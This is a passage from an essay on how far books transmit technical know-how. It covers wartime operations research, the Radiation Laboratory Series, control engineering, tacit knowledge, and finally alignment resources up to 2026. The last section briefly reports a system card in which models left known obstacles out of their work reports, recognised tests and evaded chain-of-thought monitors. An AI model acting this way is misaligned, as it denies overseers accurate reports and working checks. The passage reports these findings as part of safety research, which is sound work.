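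The calculation showed that a setting of 25 feet would at least triple the chance of success. The command adopted that setting and told pilots not to attack submarines that had been submerged for more than half a minute. Within a few months, attacks were more than twice as effective. Morse and Kimball estimated that a similar improvement from larger charges or better aiming equipment would have taken years and cost millions of dollars.

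### Lanchester's equations

Morse and Kimball wanted general theories as well as individual cases. For combat they used equations that the British engineer F. W. Lanchester had worked out during the First World War. Lanchester contrasted sword fighting, in which each soldier fights one opponent at a time, with modern gunfire, in which everyone on one side can fire at anyone on the other.

Suppose that two forces have m and n soldiers, all equally well armed. With guns, each side's losses are proportional to the number of enemies firing at it. In suitable units of time,

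dm/dt = −n and dn/dt = −m

Multiplying the first equation by m and the second by n shows that m² and n² fall at the same rate, so m² − n² stays constant throughout the battle. A force's fighting strength is therefore proportional to the square of its numbers.

If 1,000 Red soldiers fight 1,000 Blue soldiers all at once, neither side has an advantage. But suppose the Red general fights half of the Blue force at a time. In the first battle, m² − n² is 1,000² − 500², or 750,000. When the last of the 500 Blue soldiers falls, 866 Red soldiers (√750,000) are left. They then meet the other 500. This time m² − n² is 750,000 − 250,000, or 500,000, and 707 Red soldiers survive. In a series of equal duels, Red would have lost one soldier for each Blue soldier, so dividing the enemy would have gained nothing.

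The equations give only averages, and a small battle can turn out quite differently. Morse and Kimball calculated the chances when five equally armed units fight three. Under the square law, the larger side wins with four survivors on average, but the smaller side wins about 11 per cent of the time. In a series of duels, the smaller side wins about 23 per cent of the time.

Morse and Kimball presented much of this theory as a direction for research, and their evidence about which law applied was mixed. Their records of combat between American and Japanese fighter planes fitted a model of separate duels better than the square law, because the Japanese lost about ten planes for each American one, whatever the number of planes involved. Yet in the next chapter they called air combat an obvious application of the square law, because American fighters flew in groups of two or three and Japanese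 fighters usually flew alone. They didn't mention this conflict in either passage, and an analyst would have needed to resolve it before recommending larger formations.

### Random search

The theory of search had a better record in operations. Its details were in the separate textbook by Koopman, and Morse and Kimball took one theorem from it for general use. Suppose that a target lies somewhere in an area A, and searchers have so far covered an area a. If they cover a little more, da, the chance that this new piece contains the target is da/A. The chance P₀ that they have still not found it therefore falls according to

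dP₀/da = −P₀/A

and the chance that they have found it is

P = 1 − e^(−a/A)

This assumes that the target is equally likely to be anywhere in the area, that the searchers cover it at random, with some overlap, and that they find any target in the water they cover. With a sweep rate of 300 square miles an hour, aircraft need about 433 hours to cover 130,000 square miles. A random search of that length has a 63 per cent chance of finding a submarine that stays in the area, and a search twice as long has an 86 per cent chance. A search planned to avoid any overlap would find a stationary target within 433 hours, so the formula also shows what better planning could gain.

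The same mathematics applies to mines, shells and submarines on patrol. In one example, a submarine watching a shipping lane averages one sighting per passing ship, though by chance it sees some ships more than once and misses others. Each sighting has a one in four chance of leading to a sinking, so one submarine sinks 1 − e^(−0.25), or 22 per cent, of the traffic. Two sink 39 per cent, three 53 per cent and four 63 per cent. Each additional submarine adds less, because the others have already sunk more of its potential targets.

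The calculation changes if submarines call each other to every ship they find. Three submarines that each have a one in four chance of sinking a ship have a 58 per cent chance between them. Morse and Kimball reported that such analysis suggested using groups of about three in the Pacific. Once crews had practised the tactic, each submarine in such a group sank about 50 per cent more than one working alone.

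Search theory also explained why an airborne magnetic detector worked in the Strait of Gibraltar after crews had flown thousands of hours with it over the North Atlantic and found nothing. The detector could sense a submerged submarine only from about 100 yards, so its sweep rate was between a fiftieth and a hundredth of radar's. But German submarines were passing through the strait underwater by day, where radar could not detect them, and the channel was narrow enough for a few aircraft to cover. The analyst at Casablanca had helped lay out the barrier these aircraft formed. After it trapped three submarines, no others tried to enter the Mediterranean for more than six months.

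### Operational experiments

Most of these studies used records of real fighting, in which several things usually changed at once. One American bomber command in the Pacific began spending more than 10 per cent of its flying time on practice, and within three months each plane was about ten times as effective against small targets. But in the same months ground crews made the planes lighter, the weather improved and the command changed its formations. Morse and Kimball attributed most of the improvement to practice, though they could not separate its effect from those of the other changes using the records.

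Analysts can also go wrong by using the same records to choose a tactic and to test it. Analysts who studied 477 attacks by Japanese suicide planes found that large ships did better when they turned sharply, but destroyers did worse, partly because the rolling spoiled their gunners' aim. Ships that followed the tactics recommended in the study were hit in 29 per cent of attacks, and other ships in 47 per cent. These percentages apparently come from the same attacks the analysts used to choose the tactics, so they probably exaggerate the benefit. A fair test would need data from later attacks or a trial.

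Morse and Kimball devoted a chapter to such trials. An operational experiment, unlike a training exercise, is mainly meant to measure how equipment and people perform together. Ordinary crews should therefore run the equipment, with no more warning than they would have in battle, while separate observers record what happens without interfering. The experimenters should vary the conditions one at a time and measure how much the crews improve with practice. They also need a preliminary theory, even if it turns out to be wrong, so they can decide what to measure. Staff should work out the results during the trial, because nobody can easily go back for a missing measurement once the crews and ships have dispersed.

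How to test equipment depends on how the forces will use it. A pilot who fires several hundred rockets at a land range over several weeks learns to correct his aim by landmarks, so his scores are a poor measure of a new rocket sight. In battle he would make only one or two passes at a target. Morse and Kimball recommended testing with several squadrons against a target towed at sea, attacking from different directions on different days.

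They also showed how to separate a crew's errors from those of its weapons. If a plane drops bombs in pairs, both bombs in a pair share the same aiming error, so the distance between them comes only from the bombs. In a worked example of 20 pairs, the bombs had a standard deviation of 18 feet about the midpoint of their pair. Multiplying by √2 gives 25 feet for a single bomb. The scatter of the midpoints, after a small correction, gives the aiming error. With both numbers, a command could judge whether to retrain crews or look for better bombs.

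### What the rules leave to judgement

A reader could follow several parts of the method as rules, including the sweep-rate formulas, the chi-squared test and the pairing of bombs. The hemibel is a looser guide, since Morse and Kimball themselves acted on smaller differences. They gave no rule for choosing the measure, though they often considered that choice the most important decision in a study. For a traffic system, they said the executive must help to decide whether the measure should be fewer accidents, more traffic or the ratio of the two. They also warned that a choice of units could settle a question in advance by leaving something out, such as the effect of bombing on morale.

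Finding the right explanation also took judgement, and a plausible one could be wrong. By June 1944 American submarines had reported 27 Japanese submarine attacks that missed them. Crews of sunk submarines could not report the attacks that succeeded. American attacks on Japanese submarines had hit 17 times and missed 26, so analysts assumed that Japanese attacks hit and missed in the same ratio. This implied that Japanese submarines had sunk about 18 American submarines, close to the roughly 15 losses the analysts could not otherwise explain.

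The agreement was misleading. Japanese submarines turned out to have sunk far fewer than 18, and many of the unexplained losses were due to mines and accidents. The arithmetic was correct, but it rested on the false assumption that the two sides shot equally well. The study still did some good, because it led the Navy to fit torpedo detectors and change its tactics. Captains' reports suggested that these precautions saved three or four submarines.

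Morse and Kimball admitted that improving operations needs "a certain flair which comes with practice" and which is difficult to put into words. They thought a formal course could teach only the fundamentals, and that people had to learn the rest as apprentices. They were much less willing to rely on the unstated judgement of the people they studied. They wrote that the opinions of a few dozen veterans were an "extremely shaky foundation" because people remember exciting events and forget the rest. Yet they sent analysts to question crews straight after a mission, since that was often the only way to learn important facts.

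It is unclear how far the analysts brought a scientific method to the Navy. INFORMS (2015) notes that people often described the wartime work only vaguely, as the application of "scientific method". According to an article on the blog of CASTAC, a group of anthropologists who study science and technology, wartime analysts who used the phrase were not necessarily claiming that science gave them superior authority.

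In *The heuristics of war*, Thomas (2007) compared the pre-war research of Morse and Patrick Blackett, a British physicist who also became a leader of wartime operational research. He found that both saw science as creative work that relied on a scientist's skill and judgement. Military planners already had technically sophisticated heuristics, or working rules. Thomas argued that the scientists studied these rules with the same discipline they had applied to their own research, rather than trying to replace them.

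The depth-charge case fits Thomas's account well. Squadrons had already framed the question and argued over the answers, and the analyst worked out which setting was best. The dispute over guns on merchant ships also began among officers, but there the analyst changed the measure they were using. The study of inshore flying fits even less well, because the planning staff had not known there was a problem. Thomas's account therefore explains how analysts learned which questions mattered to a navy better than it explains how they came to reject some of the navy's answers. A reader could use the book's formulas to learn how to calculate a sweep rate, but the analysts had learned what a patrol was for from the officers who planned it.

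## What readers could learn from the books and what they could not, 1947 to the 1970s

The Series sold well for such specialised books. Physics Today reported that McGraw-Hill had sold over 150,000 copies by the spring of 1951. That is an average of more than 5,500 copies of each technical volume, which is more than the number of staff at the Radiation Laboratory at the end of the war. OSRD bought about 400 copies of each volume, which could account for only about 7 per cent of the total. New volumes cost roughly $6 to $8.50 in 1948. A complete set would have cost about $190, so many buyers probably took only the volumes they needed.

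### What reviewers thought

John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, reviewed the volumes on Loran, klystrons, duplexers and receivers in June 1948. He called them "mines of information both theoretical and empirical" and thought books on similar subjects were rarely as complete. Some of the material on klystrons was unavailable anywhere else. Although duplexers were a narrow subject, Pierce found that the volume on them contained a surprising amount about waveguides in general, including an analysis of the magic T.

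Pierce also complained that the books' organisation suffered because many authors had written them as an assigned task, to a deadline they missed. The authors had not always connected their work with earlier research, and some references were missing. One passage confused a technical term, the Kipp point, with an author's name. He found it rather overwhelming that, even with so much material, the books could not be complete or entirely up to date.

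Pierce could judge the books' accuracy and coverage, but his review is weak evidence of how well they taught newcomers. He worked at the one laboratory that Rabi had expected to keep the knowledge anyway, and he could fill many of the gaps himself. He began his review by saying that the books would bring back pleasant memories for anyone who had worked on radar or Loran, but a newcomer had no such experience to help them follow a badly organised chapter.

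Another reviewer, later in 1948, did consider newcomers. He compared the Series volume on microwave transmission circuits with Theodore Moreno's *Microwave Transmission Design Data*, a 248-page book on the same subject. He expected Moreno's book to help a novice because it explained the basic quantities simply and gave concrete examples. He thought the 725-page Series volume was valuable chiefly for its measurements. Physics Today quoted Ridenour's description of the Series as a "compendium of basic information", and a compendium is most useful to someone who already knows what to look up.

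### *Theory of Servomechanisms*

Volume 25 of the Series did more than the others to make control engineering a subject that universities could teach. Bissell called it perhaps the most influential American publication of the 1940s on control. David Mindell, a historian of technology at MIT, wrote that it became a canonical text and introduced a generation of engineers to the new discipline.

A servomechanism measures the difference between what a machine is doing and what it should be doing, and uses that difference to correct the machine. A radar that follows an aircraft automatically needs one to keep its antenna on the target. Ivan Getting wrote in his introduction to the volume that servo engineers had trouble agreeing on a definition.

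The book starts with examples of servo systems and the mathematics that describes them, then covers components and general design. Later chapters deal with radar data that arrive in pulses and with how to design a servo that follows a moving target when the signal is noisy. Many of the examples come from the laboratory's own equipment, including the SCR-584, a radar that tracked aircraft for anti-aircraft guns.

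Servos are hard to design mainly because corrections take time. A weak correction leaves the antenna lagging behind the aircraft. A strong one that arrives late can push the antenna further in the wrong direction and make it swing back and forth. A designer needs to know how strong the correction can be before this happens, preferably without testing it on a gun mount, which the swinging could wreck.

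### How the Nichols chart works

The volume's best-known tool is a chart named after Nathaniel Nichols, one of its editors. A designer can use it to predict, from measurements made with the feedback disconnected, how a servo will behave when it is correcting itself.

The designer first feeds a steady oscillation into the disconnected system and compares the output with the input. The ratio of their sizes is the open-loop gain, and the delay, as a fraction of a cycle, gives the phase. Engineers combine the two in one complex number, G. When the designer reconnects the feedback, the input to the system becomes the error, which is the command minus the output. Therefore

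output = G × (command − output)

and

output/command = G/(1 + G)

The size of this last ratio, usually written M, shows how closely the servo follows a command at that frequency. When M is 1, the antenna swings as far as it should, and when M is 1.5, it swings 50% too far. If G is −1 (a gain of 1 and a delay of half a cycle), the denominator is zero and the servo can keep oscillating without a command.

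Suppose an antenna drive has G = 14.14/(iω(1 + 0.1iω)), where ω is the frequency in radians per second and i is the square root of −1. The table shows the open-loop values at four frequencies and the closed-loop ratios that follow from them.

| Frequency | Open-loop gain | Phase | M | M if the designer doubles the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.53 | −117° | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| 10 | 1.00 | −135° | 1.31 | 1.36 |
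| 15 | 0.52 | −146° | 0.82 | 1.76 |
| 20 | 0.32 | −153° | 0.43 | 1.22 |

Doubling the gain lets the antenna respond to faster movements, but at 15 radians per second it now swings 76 per cent too far.

Without the Nichols chart, engineers in the 1940s would have had to calculate each value of M by hand for every gain they wanted to try. On the chart, phase runs along the bottom and gain up the side, and printed curves join all the points that have the same value of M. The designer plots the open-loop measurements and reads M where the plot crosses the curves. Because the gain is in decibels, a logarithmic scale, doubling it adds about 6. To see the effect, the designer slides the whole plot up by that amount and reads the curves again.

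Albert Hall, at MIT's separate Servomechanisms Laboratory, had developed an earlier version of Nichols's chart in his 1943 doctoral thesis, which first circulated as a confidential document. Bissell explained in *A History of Automatic Control* that Hall drew the response as a curve around a central point, and the lines of constant M were circles. Changing the gain stretches or shrinks Hall's curve, whereas the curve on Nichols's chart keeps its shape. Nichols's chart also makes it easier to plan an extra circuit to improve the servo, because the designer can add the circuit's decibels and degrees to those already plotted.

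A reader could learn all this from the books and check it on a test bench. But the reader still had to decide how much overshoot was acceptable, which depended on what the antenna or gun was for.

### Pulses and random errors

Radar gave control engineers a problem that older servos did not have, because a radar detects its target only at intervals. The mathematician Witold Hurewicz wrote the chapter on this problem. According to Bissell, he described what engineers now call the z-transform, the standard way of analysing such systems.

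A servo that measures its error only at intervals can become unstable if it corrects too strongly. If it corrects a fraction k of its error after each measurement, the remaining error is 1 − k times the previous one. With k at 0.5, the error halves each time. With k at 1.5, the antenna overshoots by half the original error, then by a quarter, and still settles. Above 2, each correction leaves a larger error than before. A servo that measured its error continuously and moved at a speed proportional to it would settle at any strength, so an engineer used to continuous signals could easily build an unstable radar servo.

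The chapters on noise use statistics of how targets move and how radar signals fluctuate. The designer picks the settings that minimise the average squared error. Ralph Phillips, another of the editors, had led the laboratory's use of these ideas, which came largely from the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener.

Mindell pointed out a weakness in Wiener's use of this criterion to predict where an aircraft would be when a shell reached it. A shell that exploded more than about ten metres away did no damage, so misses of 20 and 100 metres were equally useless, but squared error counts the second as 25 times worse. A reader could follow the mathematics and still minimise the wrong quantity, much as an analyst could judge guns by the aircraft they shot down when their purpose was to protect ships.

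### How much credit the volume deserves

*Theory of Servomechanisms* was one of several early books on control. *The First Dozen Control Books in English*, a list on an MIT web page, puts it ninth, after Hall's thesis and books by Hendrik Bode and LeRoy MacColl. Bissell credited the wartime groups at the Radiation Laboratory, Hall's laboratory and Bell with most of what engineers now call classical control. He also described an explosion of papers and textbooks from 1944, including some from Germany and the Soviet Union. Arnold Tustin in Britain, and Rudolf Oldenbourg and Hans Sartorius in Germany, developed their own ways of handling data that arrive at intervals.

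Control engineering would therefore probably have become a discipline without volume 25. The book made the subject easier to learn by collecting methods from communications, mathematics and gunnery, which mattered because knowledge of them had spread unevenly. Tustin worked on control systems for guns from the late 1930s, but his group seems not to have known Nyquist's test for stability until well into the 1940s.

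Teaching also needed institutions. *The Development of Control Engineering in Britain* dates Cambridge University's control research group to 1947 and its postgraduate course to 1954. The course was mainly for graduates who had spent some time in industry. Engineering societies reorganised to make room for the subject, and an international federation followed in 1957.

The new textbooks presented a tidier subject than their authors had known. Bissell noted in *Textbooks and subtexts* that engineers had argued about control at technical meetings after the war, but that these arguments were missing from textbooks by the end of the 1940s. Students could therefore learn the accepted method more quickly, but not why competent people had once preferred another one.

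Dover reissued James and colleagues' book unaltered in 1965, although control engineers were by then moving to newer methods that relied on digital computers.

### Operations research in the classroom

Morse and Kimball's readers had a shorter book and no equivalent of the Nichols chart. Many of the field's promoters doubted that a book would be enough. In 1951 the National Research Council's *Operations Research*, a report by a committee that included Morse, announced plans for conferences, a survey of available people and a training programme, as well as publications.

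The committee argued that operations research needed people with scientific training. They needed statistics, because operations repeat, and habits of observation and experiment that they could apply to unfamiliar subjects. Its example was Cecil Gordon, a geneticist who studied aircraft maintenance for the Royal Air Force. His work greatly increased flying hours without adding maintenance staff, and it used no genetics. If the committee was right, a manager who read Morse and Kimball carefully would still lack something that Gordon had learned in a laboratory. The committee also thought that the main contribution of a study was often a new measure of performance, and Morse and Kimball had no rule for devising one.

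William Jewell, who later taught at Berkeley, was a graduate student at MIT in the mid-1950s. Several universities had started classes in operations research by 1950, but Jewell (1977) recalled in *The Analytic Methods of Operations Research* that MIT still had no formal curriculum in the subject. The students' only texts were brief notes by Morse, Kimball, Koopman and others, reports from the RAND Corporation, a military research institute, and two books on game theory and linear programming. They were at least close to people who had done the work. Morse taught at MIT and had become the first president of the Operations Research Society of America in 1952.

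At the society's 1955 meeting, Jewell heard two theoretical papers, eight papers on applications such as production scheduling, and 24 shorter contributions. By his account, the joint meeting planned for November 1976 had about 980 papers. More than 40 American colleges and universities taught the subject, and over 400 textbooks on its methods were in print, about half of them on linear programming.

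### The turn to mathematics

Linear programming finds the best way to divide limited resources when costs and outputs rise in proportion to the quantities involved. One of the texts Jewell used was a paperback about mixing peanuts and cashews. Suppose that a company has 90 kilograms of peanuts and 50 of cashews. Its cheap mix is three-quarters peanuts and earns $1 a kilogram, and its better mix is half peanuts and earns $1.50. If it makes a kilograms of the cheap mix and b of the better one, it wants the largest value of a + 1.5b, subject to

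0.75a + 0.5b ≤ 90 and 0.25a + 0.5b ≤ 50

The possible plans form a four-sided area on a graph, and a best plan always lies at a corner. Making only the better mix earns $150 and making only the cheap one earns $120. The corner where both kinds of nut run out, at 80 kilograms of the cheap mix and 60 of the better one, earns $170.

Real problems have too many corners to check them all. George Dantzig's simplex method moves from one corner to a better one until no neighbour is better. For a problem with m constraints, it usually took about 2m to 3m steps, and Jewell noted that nobody had a satisfactory theory of why it was so fast.

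This kind of problem suits a textbook because the student has all the numbers, knows what to maximise and can check the answer. During the war, Morse and Kimball's analysts usually had to work out what the problem was. For example, nobody had asked them whether patrol planes were flying too close to the shore.

Thomas's *Rational Action* (2015), as summarised in a review by Tom Kelsey of King's College London, explains the turn to mathematics by the problems that industry had after the war, whereas historians have often explained it as a bid for prestige. New and complicated technology had given analysts plenty of problems during the war, but post-war industry had few like them. Analysts turned to theories of decision-making, such as linear programming and inventory management, because these could help with problems that companies did have. On this account, theory helped the field survive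 outside the military.

### Ackoff's complaint

Russell Ackoff, who had helped build operations research as an academic subject, thought the field had given up too much. In 1957 he, C. West Churchman and E. Leonard Arnoff published *Introduction to Operations Research*, an early textbook with a chapter on formulating problems. That year, as president of the American society, he urged its members to take on larger questions, including national planning.

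Charles Hitch of RAND answered that operations researchers were generally better suited to lower-level problems. He feared they would damage the field's reputation if they took on issues that other policy advisers understood better. Most of the profession did not follow Ackoff. By 1970, according to *Rational Action*, he was calling the discipline scientifically dead, and he cut his ties with it.

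Ackoff made his fullest attack in 1979, in *The Future of Operational Research Is Past*. He complained that people had come to identify the field with mathematical models and algorithms rather than with the ability to formulate managers' problems and get solutions put into practice. He thought managers usually face tangles of problems that affect one another, rather than separate problems with fixed data, and that an analyst who solves one problem in isolation may make the others worse.

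Jewell's survey, written two years earlier, answers much of this. He thought linear programming succeeded mainly because it was a useful model. Accountants and many production engineers already treated many costs as proportional to quantity, at least as a first approximation. Transport planners, hospital managers and engineers routinely used the field's methods. The cost of solving a problem with 200 constraints had fallen from $1,000 in 1956 to under $20, so companies could use techniques that had once been academic exercises.

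The reply shows that the mathematics was useful, but Ackoff could accept that and still object to how the field trained people. Four hundred books on methods could produce graduates who were good at solving problems that somebody else had formulated. The wartime analysts had learned to formulate problems by working at naval headquarters, and universities had no easy substitute for that experience. Consulting firms may have come closer to providing one. Arthur D. Little, one of the first to have an operations research group, had its executives deliver the analysts' advice so that it would fit each client's values and organisation.

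### Books or people

Thousands of people left the Radiation Laboratory at about the time its books were written, and they took their knowledge with them, so many of the Series' apparent effects could have come from the people or from the books. The front matter of *Theory of Servomechanisms*, edited by James, Nichols and Phillips, lists one editor at each of Purdue University, the University of Southern California and the Taylor Instrument Companies, where Nichols was director of research. Students and engineers at all three could learn the subject from the book or from one of its editors.

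Some important results came too early for the books to have caused them. In December 1945 Edward Purcell, Henry Torrey and Robert Pound detected nuclear magnetic resonance, the response of atomic nuclei to radio waves in a magnetic field. All three were writing for the Series, but none of their volumes had appeared. Wartime work on crystal rectifiers gave physicists experience in preparing silicon and germanium, which helped Bell develop the transistor. Bell's physicists built the first one in December 1947, before Torrey and Whitmer's volume came out.

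The best evidence of what the books could teach comes from readers who had no veterans to ask. The electronics website Hackaday published an engineer's recollections of a company that bought the complete set in the late 1980s. The excitement puzzled him at first because the circuits used vacuum tubes, but he later used the *Waveguide Handbook* often and learned about timing signals from the Loran volume. Colleagues took the antenna volume from each other's desks.

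Readers of the article added their own stories. One, born in 1936, found the Series in the state library at Albany, New York, when he was in high school. He hand-copied ten chapters of the volume on waveforms and had to unlearn much of what pre-war radio books had taught him. Another was losing at least half his signal power in a radar product he was developing in the late 1990s. He found the type of junction he needed in the duplexer volume and scaled it to his own frequency.

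These accounts are from memory, and people who got nothing from the Series had little reason to write in. The engineers also had training that the authors could take for granted. But the schoolboy had no connection with the laboratory, and he learned enough from one volume to choose a career in electronics.

Harvard's Radio Research Laboratory, which grew out of the Radiation Laboratory and worked on jamming and deceiving enemy radar, is a rough comparison. Frederick Terman directed its staff of about 800, a fifth as many as the Radiation Laboratory had. Because countermeasures stayed secret, the laboratory never published much about what it had achieved. Its staff released some general theory in *Very High-Frequency Techniques*, a two-volume work that McGraw-Hill published in 1947.

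Research on countermeasures continued after 1945, partly because Terman went back to Stanford and hired some of his wartime staff, who worked on military electronics there. This suggests that books were not essential, and that people can keep a field going if somebody continues to employ them.

Comparing the two laboratories is a weak test, though, because they differed in size and subject, and Harvard's did publish some theory. Its former staff could also read the Series, which covered many of the tubes, antennas and receivers they needed. Countermeasures had few customers besides the armed forces, who could share secret reports with their contractors. Secrecy also makes it hard to tell how much outsiders would have done with a full set of books. The comparison can still show that a small, well-funded community with security clearances could manage without publishing, although an outsider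 such as a schoolboy in Albany could not have joined it by reading.

### Copying a laser

Collins studied a case in which scientists had both written sources and people to learn from. Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) recounts that in 1970 he was looking for a master's thesis subject when he came across a group at the University of Essex that was trying to copy a new type of laser. The TEA laser makes infrared light by sending an electrical discharge across carbon dioxide gas at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had built it, and descriptions were in print.

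For *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins interviewed scientists at British laboratories that were trying to build the TEA laser and traced where each laboratory had got its information. He had not set out to study tacit knowledge, and he added the term after a referee pointed out that this was what he had found.

He stated the results most bluntly in his 1985 book *Changing Order*, in a passage that the web page *Collins* quotes. No scientist built a working laser from written sources alone, and everyone who succeeded had got something essential from personal contact. No one succeeded by learning from a go-between who had not built one. Even contact with a successful builder did not guarantee success.

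One difficulty was that the leads to the laser's electrodes had to be short, but a circuit diagram does not show how long a lead should be. A scientist could copy the diagram correctly, get a laser that did not work and have no idea why. A builder whose laser worked might not know that his short leads mattered, and so could not have warned anyone.

The study covered only a few laboratories, some of which were competing and withheld information. The written sources were journal articles, and an account as long as a volume of the Series might have mentioned the leads. But even with more space, an author has to realise that a detail matters before including it.

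Collins later found a slower case. Russian physicists had measured the quality factor of sapphire, which shows how slowly a vibrating crystal loses energy, and Western laboratories took about 20 years to repeat the result. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2000) attributed part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge and also stressed trust. A group that fails to reproduce a measurement has to decide whether it lacks a skill or the original claim is wrong, and it is easier to keep trying after meeting the people who made the claim.

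### Nuclear weapons design

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi (1995) made a bolder argument in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. They interviewed current and retired staff of the American weapons laboratories and compared the interviews with the history of other countries' programmes.

The designers had computer programs, archives and decades of test results, but they still relied on judgement. The programs simplified the physics, so a designer had to know when to trust their results and how far a new weapon could depart from one that had worked. New designers learned this over years, from experienced colleagues and by comparing their predictions with test explosions. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if testing and design stopped for long enough, this judgement would disappear with the people who had it, and anyone who later wanted a bomb would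 have to reinvent much of it, even with the documents.

They found support in the early programmes. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, and Britain had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos. Both still needed years of their own experiments, but both also had to produce plutonium, so missing know-how cannot explain all of the delay.

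In the 1960s, by contrast, the American weapons laboratory at Livermore asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources. They produced a design that experts thought would work. Nobody built it, so the experiment tested how much a reader could learn about design but not about manufacture, where many of the Soviet and British difficulties arose.

That distinction fits the Series well. An engineer whose waveguide window did not match Marcuvitz's formula could tell from the measured reflection roughly what had gone wrong, and fix it without an expert beside him. The scientists Collins studied could learn much less from their failures, because a laser that does not work gives few clues to the cause.

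Someone making crystals from Torrey and Whitmer's book would have been in a similar position to the laser builders. The book describes the etching and the tapping, and a reader could measure the finished crystal's noise, but could not tell from that which step had spoiled it.

Few readers had to make their own crystals. After the war they could buy crystals, magnetrons and klystrons, some of them cheaply as military surplus, from manufacturers whose workers had learned to make them during the war. People who had never met anyone from the laboratory could learn radar design from the Series, partly because they could buy the parts that took the skills it conveyed least well to make.

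## What alignment laboratories have written down, to late 2026

Someone who wanted to learn alignment in late 2026 could find textbooks, courses, software and many papers online, most of them free. They could also download small AI models to practise on, much as post-war engineers could buy magnetrons. They could find much less about how the leading companies train their largest models, or how those companies' researchers decide which results to believe.

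### Textbooks, courses and shared software

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, wrote *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024) for university students. It explains how modern AI works and then covers safety engineering, ethics and governance. Students learn how to break a risk into its parts and how to borrow ideas from older industries, such as using several independent safeguards in case one fails, but not how to run experiments.

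The *AI Safety Atlas*, an online textbook from the French Centre for AI Safety, is closer to current technical research. It has chapters on testing models for dangerous abilities, supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. A reader who finishes it should be able to follow many new papers and see which problem each addresses.

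ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, teaches the practical work. Students write a small language model from scratch and train systems by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that receives a high score. They also trace how a model carries out a simple task and build tests of model behaviour. The organisers run the course in London over several weeks and put the exercises online. Many exercises come with worked solutions and automatic tests of the student's code, so someone working alone can soon find mistakes. Engineers could check their work against the *Waveguide Handbook* in much the same way.

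The UK government's AI Security Institute released Inspect, free software for testing models, in 2024. The user supplies a set of tasks, a procedure for the model to follow and a rule for scoring its answers. Inspect runs the tasks and logs what the model did. A newcomer can take someone else's test, see how it scores answers, and run it on another model. The user still has to choose tasks that measure the right thing.

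### Papers and system cards

Companies publish a good deal of research themselves. OpenAI's *Safety Systems* page lists 56 papers and posts, some of them from late 2026. One explains how OpenAI trains small classifiers that read a model's internal activity and help interrupt forbidden behaviour as it happens. Another studies what makes a model's chain of thought (the step-by-step reasoning it writes before acting) useful to the people supervising it. A third compares how models behave in safety tests and in ordinary use. Many of the 56 items, such as company policies and reports on influence operations, do not teach a research method.

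When a company releases a new model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on the model's capabilities, testing and safeguards. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes from OpenAI's November 2026 card for two models. OpenAI rated them against its danger thresholds for cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that speeds up AI research. Both models did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading people monitoring its chain of thought.

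A newcomer can learn from such a card what a leading company thinks is worth measuring and which results worry it. Outsiders will find it much harder to reproduce the results, because they lack the training data, the intermediate versions of the model and some of the tests.

Companies have also written policies on how they handle severe risks. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* (2025), a forum post, compares several of them. The policies are fairly specific about who decides but vaguer about what those people should conclude, so a reader could copy a company's committee structure without knowing what its members would accept. At OpenAI, for example, a Safety Advisory Group evaluates models and reports to the company's leadership and a board committee. Anthropic's 2025 policy required its staff, once models reached a certain level of capability, to explain how they had reduced the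 risks from misaligned models to "acceptable levels".

### Navaie's study of alignment papers

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University examined how much outsiders can check in the papers themselves. Navaie argues that alignment needs stricter standards than other AI research. Most AI researchers try to show that a system performs well on average, but alignment researchers have to show that it will not do something harmful, even rarely and even when someone tries to provoke it. If a model passes 99.9 per cent of its tests, they learn more from the 0.1 per cent it failed.

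Navaie registered a plan in advance to study at least 30 papers, chosen at random from four areas of research, with two people coding each. The published results come from a pilot of ten papers, which Navaie coded alone. Four were on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Three were on safety evaluation and red-teaming, in which researchers try to make a model misbehave. Two were on interpretability and one was on robustness, a system's ability to withstand unusual or hostile inputs.

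| What Navaie looked for | Share of the ten papers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case or adversarial results | 40% | 16.8 to 68.7% |
| Transparency and disclosure | 10% | 1.8 to 40.4% |
| Independent verification | 0% | 0 to 27.8% |
| A substantive discussion of risks or uncertainty | 90% | 59.6 to 98.2% |
| Complete reporting | 10% | 1.8 to 40.4% |

None of the ten papers cited a replication by another team, an outside audit or an outside red-team study of its main claim. Navaie concluded from the upper limit of 27.8 per cent that such checks cannot be common. That is fair, but the sample is too small to show that they are extremely rare. If a quarter of all alignment papers had an independent check, a random sample of ten would still include no checked papers about 6 per cent of the time.

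The measure also misses later checks, because a paper that announces a new result cannot cite replications done after it was published. It therefore shows only how much outside checking a paper had when it appeared, and researchers in most fields would want to know more than that about an important claim.

The 40 per cent figure for worst-case results depends on the choice of papers. All four papers on red-teaming and robustness met this standard, as their subject practically requires, and none of the other six did. A sample with more interpretability papers would probably have given a lower figure. The 90 per cent figure for discussing risks or uncertainty is encouraging, but the standard was low, since Navaie passed any paper with a limitations section that had some real content.

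Navaie also scored eight influential papers from 2017 to 2023 against eight proposed principles, giving 0 if a practice was absent, 1 if it was partly there and 2 if the paper met the standard. The papers included the 2017 paper that introduced much of RLHF, Anthropic's paper on Constitutional AI and OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4. All eight scored 0 for full reporting, which includes publishing failures, and for keeping a structured record of uncertainties. A second person scored three of the papers and agreed with Navaie on 83 per cent of the 24 scores. Navaie had picked the eight papers as illustrations and offered the exercise as a trial of the scoring method, so the results are weak evidence about the field.

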